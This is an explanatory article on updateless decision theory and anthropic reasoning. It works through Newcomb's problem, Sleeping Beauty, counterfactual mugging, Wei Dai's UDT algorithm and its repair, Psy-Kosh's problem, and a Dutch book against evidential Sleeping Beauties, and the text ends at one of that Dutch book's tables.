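# Updateless decision theory, anthropic uncertainty and the weight of improbable observers

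## Decisions by an agent that does not know which observer it is

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent plans its response to each thing it might observe, as if it had not yet observed anything, and then keeps to that plan. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set it out in 2009 as a design for the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. Much of its appeal is that an agent that cannot tell which of several identical observers it is can act without first assigning a probability to being any one of them. The main worry about the theory is that this same planning gives some weight to the observers in every universe the agent once thought possible. If a very improbable universe holds enough observers, they might determine what the agent does in an ordinary one.

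UDT departs from a standard account of choice, and the departure is hard to see without the standard account in view.

### Expected utility and evidence

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is if the agent performs the act. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given act A, and U(o) measures how strongly the agent prefers o. The agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility.

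The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility rule with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. If a walker takes the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. If she leaves it, she either gets wet in the rain (utility 0) or walks dry and unencumbered (utility 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Utilities can represent any preferences, including unselfish ones. This matters when an agent has copies, because it may or may not care about their welfare.

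The walker's 0.6 probability of rain is a prior, a probability she holds before evidence arrives. She should revise it by conditionalization when she gets evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the steps, which are to set every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose her prior also covers the morning sky, with 0.5 for a dark sky and rain, 0.1 for a bright sky and rain, 0.1 for a dark sky and no rain, and 0.3 for a bright sky and no rain. She then sees that the sky is bright. The two dark-sky possibilities drop to zero, and the remaining 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 7.5 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it.

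A decision theory is updateful if it revises beliefs first and then chooses an act. The order makes no difference for the walker, because she would have picked the same acts if she had decided the night before what to do under each sky.

Conditionalization does not specify which prior to start from. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, which for them means at least assigning equal probability to certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This requirement, the principle of indifference, appears in nearly every argument about identical observers.

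### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about what "the probability of an outcome given the act" means. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

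Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. She therefore takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Her choice cannot change what is in the box. If x is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000x and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. She therefore takes both, since that is worth more for every value of x.

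The usual complaint against CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem is odd and rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can also concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that the act itself is irrational. Conceding this takes them about halfway to the updateless position, which holds that the best disposition also determines which act is rational.

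EDT and CDT can conflict even without a predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. If the players think exactly alike and know it, each player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates but does not cause it. EDT therefore favours cooperating, while CDT favours refusing. An agent with exact copies of itself is always in this position.

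### Sleeping Beauty

In the umbrella case and in Newcomb's problem, the agent knows who and when she is but is unsure what the world is like. Anthropic (or self-locating) uncertainty is uncertainty about which observer one is, or where or when one is, and it can remain even for someone who has a complete description of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* recounts the philosopher John Perry's example of a professor who correctly believes that a meeting starts at noon but sits motionless in his office at noon. He gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*, although he has learned nothing new about what time it starts. David Lewis proposed that beliefs like this one concern centered worlds, each a possible world together with a time and an individual in it.

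The standard puzzle comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and between the two wakings they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. She knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

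One argument for 1/2 is that the coin is fair and Beauty learns nothing by waking, since she was sure all along that she would wake. A similarly short argument for 1/3 is that, over many runs of the experiment, about a third of the wakings follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 differently. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it Monday rather than Tuesday, so the two tails wakings must be equally probable for her. It should not matter if the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking. In that case, if she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. The heads waking and the Monday tails waking must therefore also be equally probable. All three probabilities are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

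Elga accepts the drawback that Beauty's confidence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has received no information that rules out any possible world. He attributes the change to the date having become relevant to how the coin landed. On waking she gives heads a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and zero if it is Tuesday, so her overall confidence in heads, a weighted average of the two, must be below 1/2.

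Two general rules lie behind the two answers. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states both and applies them to Beauty.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps her prior probability for each possible universe, then reasons as if she were drawn at random from a set of observers in the actual universe, called her reference class. If that class contains only Beauty's wakings, heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails wakings split the other half equally.

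Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from all the observers she might be, across all possible universes. She therefore favours universes in proportion to how many observers in her situation they contain. All three wakings occur in universes with a prior probability of 1/2, so each gets a probability of 1/3. (Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* popularised these terms, calls this rule the combination of SIA and SSA, but Armstrong's shorter usage is now the common one.)

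| What Beauty considers | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It is Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row is a problem for SSA. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, a Beauty who follows SSA and learns that it is Monday assigns a probability of 2/3 to heads, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. SIA avoids this problem but has another that is at least as bad. If tails means a thousand wakings instead of two, a Beauty who follows SIA assigns a probability of only 1/1001 to heads on waking, with no other evidence.

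SSA also has a difficulty of its own, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class, as Bostrom shows in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of that book. Suppose that Beauty is the only observer who ever exists, and that her reference class contains all her waking periods, including the Sunday briefing and the Monday afternoon when the researchers tell her the date. The heads universe then has three such periods, and in one of them she wakes without knowing the day. The tails universe has four, and in two of them she wakes without knowing the day. Her evidence is thus 1/3 likely on heads and 1/2 likely on tails, and with equal priors the probability of heads is 2/5. If the class also includes a very large number of people who have nothing to do with the experiment, the probability tends to 1/3. Bostrom concludes that the puzzle as usually posed has no single answer,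 and he allows that the choice of class may be partly subjective, as the choice of a prior is.

Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, objects to reference classes because nobody has a clear criterion for what counts as an observer, and asks whether a one-line program that prints one of its own variables would qualify, or two mirrors facing each other. SIA avoids this problem because its answers are the same for any reference class wide enough to include every situation the observer might be in.

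Long-run frequencies do not settle the dispute either. A Beauty who always guesses tails is right in two thirds of her wakings and in half of her experiments, and Armstrong points out that the dispute then becomes one over which of these to count. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) described opinion as split between two camps, thought both mistaken, and offered a hybrid model as a third option.

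### Copies, simulations and lost memories

One could reasonably suspect that a puzzle about an imaginary drug has little to do with how anyone should act. Elga notes that the drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes in the set-up. Few people, however, will ever have reason to believe in such a set-up. Armstrong adds that duplication and amnesia of this kind played no part in human evolution, so human intuitions about them deserve little trust.

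This situation is much less exotic for an agent that is a computer program. An operator can run the program on two machines with the same input, and neither run has any data that shows which machine it is on. Restoring the program from a saved state has the same effect as the forgetting drug. Even Newcomb's problem can take this form. If the predictor forecasts the choice by running a detailed simulation of the chooser, then a chooser looking at the two boxes cannot rule out that she is the simulation and that her choice will determine what goes into the real closed box. Philosophers also discuss a variant of Sleeping Beauty with no drug and no original Beauty, in which a coin toss determines whether one copy or two are created in identical rooms.

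In all of these cases it helps to count instances, which are more definite than observers. An instance is one occurrence, in some universe, of the agent's decision procedure receiving a given observation. Beauty's waking has one instance if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. There is also an instance in each of the two machines running the program, and one in the predictor's simulation. Counting instances requires a way to tell whether the same procedure is running on the same data, but not a theory of consciousness. Tomasik warns that even this is tricky for a human mind, with its half-forgotten and half-processed experiences. He spent most of his essay trying to repair the idea of being a random pick from a set of observers. In an ending he added in 2015, he judged most of that reasoning partly confused and proposed that an agent should think of itself as all of its copies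 at once.

If that is right, whether Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 may matter less than it seems, because a probability alone is not enough to act on. Armstrong observes that a Beauty who has adopted SSA or SIA must still decide whether to treat her other waking's choice as tied to her own, which is where EDT and CDT disagree, and how much she cares about what happens to her on the other day. Once both are decided, does an agent like Beauty still need to work out who it probably is before it can act?

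## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks what follows, in every universe the agent cares about, if the agent's decision procedure responds to an observation one way rather than another. He skips the question of which observer the agent is. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) begins with Sleeping Beauty, followed by self-locating uncertainty in general.

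### The algorithm

Dai puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return a string, Y, which is its decision. To compare Y with an alternative, Z, it works out what would be different if S returned Z instead of Y on input X.

Choosing Y most directly affects programs that run S as a subroutine. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, which affects the rest of the program's run. The choice can also affect programs that never call S. For example, a program might call S′, a routine that is written differently from S but always gives the same output for the same input. If S returns Y on input X, so does S′. The link can also be partial, as when another routine returns only the first bit of S's output. Dai calls these effects the logical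 consequences of the choice.

He then treats the physical universe as a program that somewhere runs S, or, if no program could generate the universe, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. An agent that is unsure which universe it inhabits needs preferences about a whole list of programs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The designers give S a list of programs ⟨P1, P2, …⟩, one for each universe that might be real. They also give it a utility function U over combinations of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, where E1 is everything that happens when P1 runs, and so on.
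2. S receives the input X. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates P_Y(E), the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y on X.
3. S calculates EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summing over all the combinations E, and returns the output with the highest total.

The prior is part of U. If the agent's preferences about one universe do not depend on what happens in another, U splits into a weight for each program and a utility for each program's history, and the weights are the prior. P_Y, by contrast, expresses uncertainty about mathematics, since a fixed program has a definite history that the agent may be unable to calculate.

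These steps don't require the agent to identify which call to S is "this" one. In Sleeping Beauty, the tails universe calls S twice with the same input. Both calls return the same output, and the history of that universe includes the effects of both. The agent can therefore compare outputs without assigning a probability to today being Monday.

Dai acknowledges that two parts of the design are missing. Nobody knows how to build the mathematical intuition or how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. McAllister's short formal restatement, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, requires only that the intuition's probabilities sum to 1 for each input and output, and does not specify where those probabilities come from.

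### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging is the standard example of a problem where updating changes the choice. Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin has landed heads.

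Dai writes this as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, the final balances are these:

| Response to heads | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An updateful agent that sees heads sets the probability of tails to zero, compares $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, and refuses. A UDT agent keeps both universes at their prior weight of 1/2, compares an expected $5,050 for paying with $100 for refusing, and pays. Philosophers agree on the arithmetic but dispute whether paying is rational.

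Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Paying costs $50 on average, because the agent loses $100 in half the cases. A prediction that the agent would pay is worth $5,000 on average, so paying is better if it raises the probability of that prediction by more than one percentage point. A predictor that is right 51% of the time, whichever way the agent would choose, meets this condition because paying raises the probability from 49% to 51%.

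### Choices and the predictions that depend on them

In the tails universe, nobody calls S with the input "heads". The agent's choice matters there only because Omega's prediction must agree, or tends to agree, with what S would return for that input. The prediction depends logically on the choice, and no signal passes from the choice to the prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, present UDT as the combination of two separate ideas, this logical dependence and the choice of whole policies. They illustrate the dependence with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT again favours defecting, which is worth 2p + 1 against 2p for cooperating if p is the fixed probability that the other program cooperates. But this calculation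 includes impossible cases in which one program cooperates and its duplicate defects. A UDT agent instead considers what happens if their shared algorithm returns "cooperate", which gives each program 2, or "defect", which gives each 1. It therefore cooperates, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

It is hard to say exactly what such a supposition means. A deterministic algorithm returns one output for a given input, so the claim that it returns any other is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two partial attempts at a formal account and find neither fully satisfactory. This gap hardly matters in small examples, where the problem description includes what depends on what, but it is serious for an agent in a complicated world.

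It is also unclear how much of its own later reasoning the agent should use. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski describes a version of the mugging in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that still treats both values of the digit as equally likely will pay, but one that calculates the digit and relies on the result will refuse if it finds that it has lost. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* interprets Dai's theory as committing the agent to its earlier self's beliefs about logic as well as about the world. On another common reading, the agent can use any mathematics it has worked out.

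Two related theories also make choices depend on the output of an algorithm. Dai wrote before Eliezer Yudkowsky had published his timeless decision theory (TDT), and was partly trying to build something similar from ideas already under discussion. A TDT agent represents the algorithm's output as a node in a causal graph and works out what would follow from changing it. In the usual form of TDT, the agent updates on its observations first, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Soares, also involves intervening on the algorithm's output and can be updateless. Dai favours an approach closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its output while uncertain about logic.

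### Learning without updating

Dai uses an urn of five red balls and five white ones to show how an agent that never updates can still learn. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so confident mistakes lower its score the most. The agent tries to maximize its average score over all the possible orders of the ten balls.

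Suppose the first two balls are red. The agent's input is now the history "red, red", and it must choose p for that history. Two ninths of the possible orders begin with two red balls, and S receives this input only in those orders. In the other seven ninths, its response to "red, red" makes no difference, so they add the same amount to the value of every option. Three of the remaining eight balls are red, so the part of the average score that depends on p is

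2/9 × [3/8 × log₂ p + 5/8 × log₂(1 − p)].

This is highest at p = 3/8. An agent that conditionalized on the two red balls would also say 3/8. Conditionalizing drops the irrelevant orders and divides by 2/9, and neither step changes which p is best.

In Dai's sample run, the agent's first four predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429, the same values one would get by counting the balls left in the urn. It ends with a score of about −7.98, whereas an agent that always predicted 0.5 would end with −10. The UDT agent fixes its policy at the start, but that policy assigns a different prediction to each history.

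The agent may ignore a universe in this way only if the universe never calls S with the current input and nothing in it depends logically on what S would return for that input. The irrelevant orders in the urn example meet this condition, but the tails universe in counterfactual mugging does not, because Omega's payment there depends on the response to heads. The mugging violates what economists call consequentialism, which Galanis defines as the condition that preferences do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen.

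Exceptions may be common outside carefully built examples. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of world, and that a broad prior gives some weight to worlds whose inhabitants reward the agent for what it would do elsewhere. If those rewards are large enough, the agent will act on them however much evidence it has that it lives somewhere else. Examples like the urn avoid this difficulty because the analyst supplies a prior that covers only the problem. Demski notes that even counterfactual mugging requires some reconstruction, because the story begins after the coin has landed and the analyst has to work back to a prior in which it could have landed either way.

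### The flaw in UDT1 and its repair

Dai's original algorithm, now called UDT1, chooses an output only for the input it has received. In 2010 Dai found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

To evaluate A, the copy that sees 1 has to estimate what the other copy will do on seeing 2 if S returns A on seeing 1. If it assumes that both copies will choose the same letter, A and B are both worth nothing, and if it assumes that they will choose different letters, both are worth $10. It is indifferent either way and might as well choose A. The copy that sees 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then both get nothing.

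The repaired version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. There are four:

| Response to 1 | Response to 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, and the agent needs a fixed rule to break the tie, such as taking the first one in its list. Both copies run the same code, so they settle on the same policy. The copy that sees 1 then chooses A, and the copy that sees 2 chooses B.

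In McAllister's notation, UDT1 uses a mathematical intuition M(X, Y, E), the probability of histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. UDT1.1 uses M(f, E), the probability of E if the algorithm implements the entire policy f. It picks the policy f* that maximises EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then returns f*(X). The search for f* does not depend on any input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to repeat it. However, the search is much larger than UDT1's. An agent with twenty possible inputs and two possible outputs compares only two outputs under UDT1 but more than a million policies under UDT1.1.

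A UDT1 agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would choose correctly in this game, so some readers doubted that UDT1 needed a repair. But whoever supplied that intuition would already have decided which copy should choose A, which is what the theory was meant to work out. UDT1.1 covers only agents with the same code and preferences, so it does not show how agents that want different things should coordinate.

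### A simple version for small problems

Most anthropic puzzles need neither source code nor a theory of logical dependence. Simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) is a toy version that leaves both out. A problem in SUDT consists of:

- a set W of possible worlds, with a prior probability P(w) for each world w;
- a set I of situations in which the agent might have to act, each defined by the information available to the agent there;
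- a set A(i) of available actions for each situation i;
- a set of outcomes, with an outcome function o(w, π) that gives the result of following policy π in world w;
- a utility function u over outcomes.

A policy π assigns to every situation i one of the actions in A(i). The agent should choose the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π)),

where the sum runs over all the worlds in W.

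In one variant of counterfactual mugging, a biased coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent to say H or T, and the outcome is good only if the agent says H. If it lands tails, Omega asks nothing, and the outcome is good only if Omega predicts that the agent would have said T on heads. There are two possible worlds, but the agent faces a choice in only one situation, after learning that the coin landed heads, so its policy is a single choice between H and T. If a good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one 0, the expected utility is 0.001 for H and 0.999 for T. The agent should therefore say T, even though it is certain by then that T will bring about the bad outcome in the world it is in.

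SUDT makes this look almost too easy. Many people think the agent should say H because Omega never consults the agent on tails, but the formula doesn't include that fact. The outcome function also takes the logical dependence as given, so SUDT doesn't help when it is unclear whether a prediction depends on the choice.

If a world contains a million copies of the agent in identical rooms, SUDT counts it as one world and treats all the copies as being in the same situation. The formula has no term for the probability of being any particular copy, so the number of copies affects the choice only by changing the outcome or how much the agent values it.

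### How many universes to include

These definitions don't specify which universes belong on the list. The examples use two universes, or one for each order of ten balls. An agent in the real world might include every universe consistent with some physical theory, or every universe that a computer program could generate, perhaps with more weight on those with shorter programs. Even this last list may be too narrow. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi recalls a thought experiment of Dai's in which trustworthy aliens claim to own a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer program can do this in general, so an agent whose prior covers only computable universes would have to give their claim a probability of zero, whatever evidence they offered.

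*Towards a New Decision Theory* goes much further. Dai suggests that the default setting for a general decision theory should be the Level IV multiverse proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. His reasons are that nobody can rule out Tegmark's proposal, and that an agent might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. The agent would then be optimising all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and about which it can form some intuition. It is far from clear that a real AI system would have preferences this broad.

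The size of the list of universes matters because a UDT agent never removes anything from it. After enough evidence, an updateful agent gives almost no weight to universes that fit its observations poorly. A UDT agent keeps every universe at its prior weight and can neglect one only when nothing of value there depends on its choice. Each universe added to the list is therefore another place where something of value might depend on that choice.

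### The prior as belief or as caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers several interpretations of what the weights on universes measure if they never change, and finds something arbitrary in each.

The ordinary reading is that one universe is real and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. But a prior is supposed to describe total ignorance, and any particular set of weights seems to contain information that has no obvious source. Evolution might have supplied it by building useful expectations into human brains, but Dai answers that, to the extent evolution can be trusted on this, it must itself have worked roughly like Bayesian updating, which would have needed its own prior. The problem remains if all possible universes are real and the weights express beliefs about which one the agent is in, or if some universes are more real than others.

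Dai leans towards a different reading, in which all possible universes are real and the weights express how much the agent cares about each. This is mathematically possible because the weights affect a choice only when multiplied by utilities. An agent that halves the weight of a universe and doubles all the utilities in it will choose as before. The weights are still arbitrary, but people are used to the idea of arbitrary values. On this reading, how much an improbable universe full of observers should influence an agent depends partly on what the agent values, so evidence alone cannot settle the question.

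One objection to the caring reading is that it makes it too easy to believe what one likes. Matolcsi finds it hard to accept that someone who assigns a 50% probability to Bigfoot being in the next room is merely expressing a preference, like a taste for vanilla ice cream. A reader of Dai's essay asked why, if the weights are up to the agent, it should not care only about universes where everything turns out well. The reply was that people do not have such preferences. Someone who became convinced that all possible universes are real would probably not spend all their money on lottery tickets for the sake of the universes where they win.

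## The case for choosing before observing, and the case against

Paying in counterfactual mugging means handing over $100 after the coin has already ruled out the $10,000. The main argument that this can be rational judges the choice ex ante, that is, from the standpoint before any observation. It has three premises:

- An agent should not do what it would have wanted to rule out ex ante.
- An updateful agent sometimes does this.
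- An agent that picks the best policy ex ante and then follows it never does this.

If all three premises are true, agents should choose by policy, as UDT requires. The last premise is close to true by definition, so the dispute is about the other two.

An agent can change its mind without doing anything it would have wanted to rule out, as the walker does when she leaves her umbrella at home on a bright morning. A conflict arises only if the agent departs from the response it would have chosen beforehand for that observation. Economists call such conflicts dynamic inconsistency. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, presents UDT as a remedy for them and compares them to snoozing an alarm. The comparison is imperfect because the snoozer's preferences shift as the morning approaches, whereas in the cases that motivate UDT only the agent's information changes.

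### One decider or nine

Psy-Kosh, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a case of this kind without predictors, copies or drugs. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* sets it out as follows. Ten people who want to help children in Africa sit in separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random as the only decider. On tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser gives money to a charity:

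| Deciders' answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a policy beforehand, "yea" would be worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 on average and "nay" would be worth $700, so they should agree on "nay".

Now suppose one of them learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 if the coin landed tails and 1/10 if it landed heads, so she should be 90% confident in tails. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and "nay" is still worth $700. "Yea" therefore looks better to every decider, however the coin landed. Ten people who reason like this raise $550 on average, but they would raise $700 if the deciders answered "nay".

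The 90% is correct, so the problem must be how the decider uses it. People who learn that they are not deciders should be 90% confident in heads, so they expect only 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190 if the deciders say "yea". Each person has an even chance of being a decider, so the policy is worth the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. The $910 is an accurate forecast for a decider, but it leaves out the cases in which she isn't one.

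Another diagnosis is that the decider counts the nine deciders twice, first when their number makes tails more probable and again when she credits her own answer with the whole $1,000 that all nine produce together. If she credits herself with only a ninth of the donation on tails, "nay" is again better, because "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

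A decider who follows CDT does not assume that the others' answers depend on hers. If she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 to her and "nay" only $70, because a lone "nay" on tails loses everything. If she expects them to say "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" only $10. She therefore gives the answer she expects from the others, so a group of such people could settle on either answer, including the worse policy that updating leads EDT to choose.

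### Copies in green and red rooms

Psy-Kosh's problem grew out of one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the deciders are copies of a single agent. The coin is a binary digit of π that the agent has not calculated. If the digit is 1 ("heads"), 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 ("tails"), 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. Someone then asks every green-room copy whether to pay $1 to each green-room copy and take $3 from each red-room copy. The deal goes ahead only if they all say yes. Each copy cares equally about all 20.

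On heads the copies gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 in total, and on tails they lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. Before any copy wakes, the policy of saying yes has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20. A copy that wakes in a green room and becomes 90% confident in heads values it at 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that the conflict came from adding up money across a varying number of copies. He then found that it also arises for an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, the expected change from saying yes is −1 paperclip before updating and +0.6 after. He concluded that agents in general would not want their future versions to update on anthropic evidence.

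In *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh replied that the copies are unnecessary. Twenty people could each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green could face the same question. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point and agreed that a person who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. So either the original argument counts against ordinary updating as well as anthropic probability, or the mistake comes after the updating, when the agent turns a probability into a choice.

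Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the mistake does come later, and that a copy should claim only its share of the responsibility. That share is 1/18 if the coin lands heads and 1/2 if it lands tails. With the paperclip payoffs, this gives 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copy refuses. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, though he was not comfortable with the alternatives either.

### From Psy-Kosh's problem to counterfactual mugging

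Answering "nay" in Psy-Kosh's problem is easier to accept than paying Omega, because a decider still gives some probability to the world where "nay" is better. An argument from July 2026 is meant to remove this difference by treating counterfactual mugging as a limiting case of Psy-Kosh's problem.

A decider who says "nay" gives up $300 in the world she thinks likely (tails) to gain $600 in the world she thinks unlikely (heads). In a group of a million, with one decider on heads and all but one of the group deciding on tails, a decider's probability of heads is one in a million. Ex ante, however, "yea" is still worth $550 and "nay" $700. As the group grows, a decider approaches certainty that her sacrifice will achieve nothing, yet "nay" remains the best policy. A person whom Omega asks for $100 is in the limiting case, where she is certain that paying will achieve nothing.

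One difference remains. In every version of Psy-Kosh's problem, someone makes a decision in the world with the reward, but Omega asks nobody anything in the world where it pays out. The argument removes this difference by supposing that Omega predicts by simulation. In the world where it may pay, Omega runs a copy of the agent, shows the copy the losing result and acts on the copy's answer. Both worlds then contain someone who faces the choice and cannot tell whether she is the copy, as in the simulated form of Newcomb's problem.

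This works only if the copy wants the original to have the money. Psy-Kosh's ten people all want the charity to receive as much as possible, so it doesn't matter which of them decides. A copy that wants money for itself gains nothing from a payment to someone outside the simulation. A comment on Psy-Kosh's problem gives an example with two strangers who do not care about each other. A coin toss selects one of them, who may give up $100 so that the other receives $10,000. Before the toss, each would want both to be bound to pay if selected, since that is worth $4,950 to each on average. Once the coin has selected her, a selfish person has no reason to pay unless she already accepts the ex ante standard.

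The reply in the 2026 argument is that a rational agent would modify itself so that its copies care about one another, and Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption in the green-room problem. An agent with the chance to do this probably would, but that is a claim about what it would have wanted beforehand, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that such wishes are binding. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, adds that Omega need not simulate an exact copy. To predict an agent that wants paperclips, Omega could run the same algorithm with a desire for staplers, and then neither version would care about helping the other. Stastny thinks that this mainly troubles followers of CDT. The equivalence is therefore convincing for agents with a shared, impersonal goal and a predictor that simulates them faithfully, but for selfish agents the argument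 for it assumes much of what it is meant to show.

### Conitzer's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have used Dutch books against both answers to Sleeping Beauty. Christopher Hitchcock's guarantees a loss for a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2, but only if she follows CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer 1/2 partly by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) shows that a different Dutch book works against her if she follows EDT.

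In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, without remembering Monday on Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she accepts everything, she loses 2 in every case:

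| Monday, Tuesday | Sunday bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |

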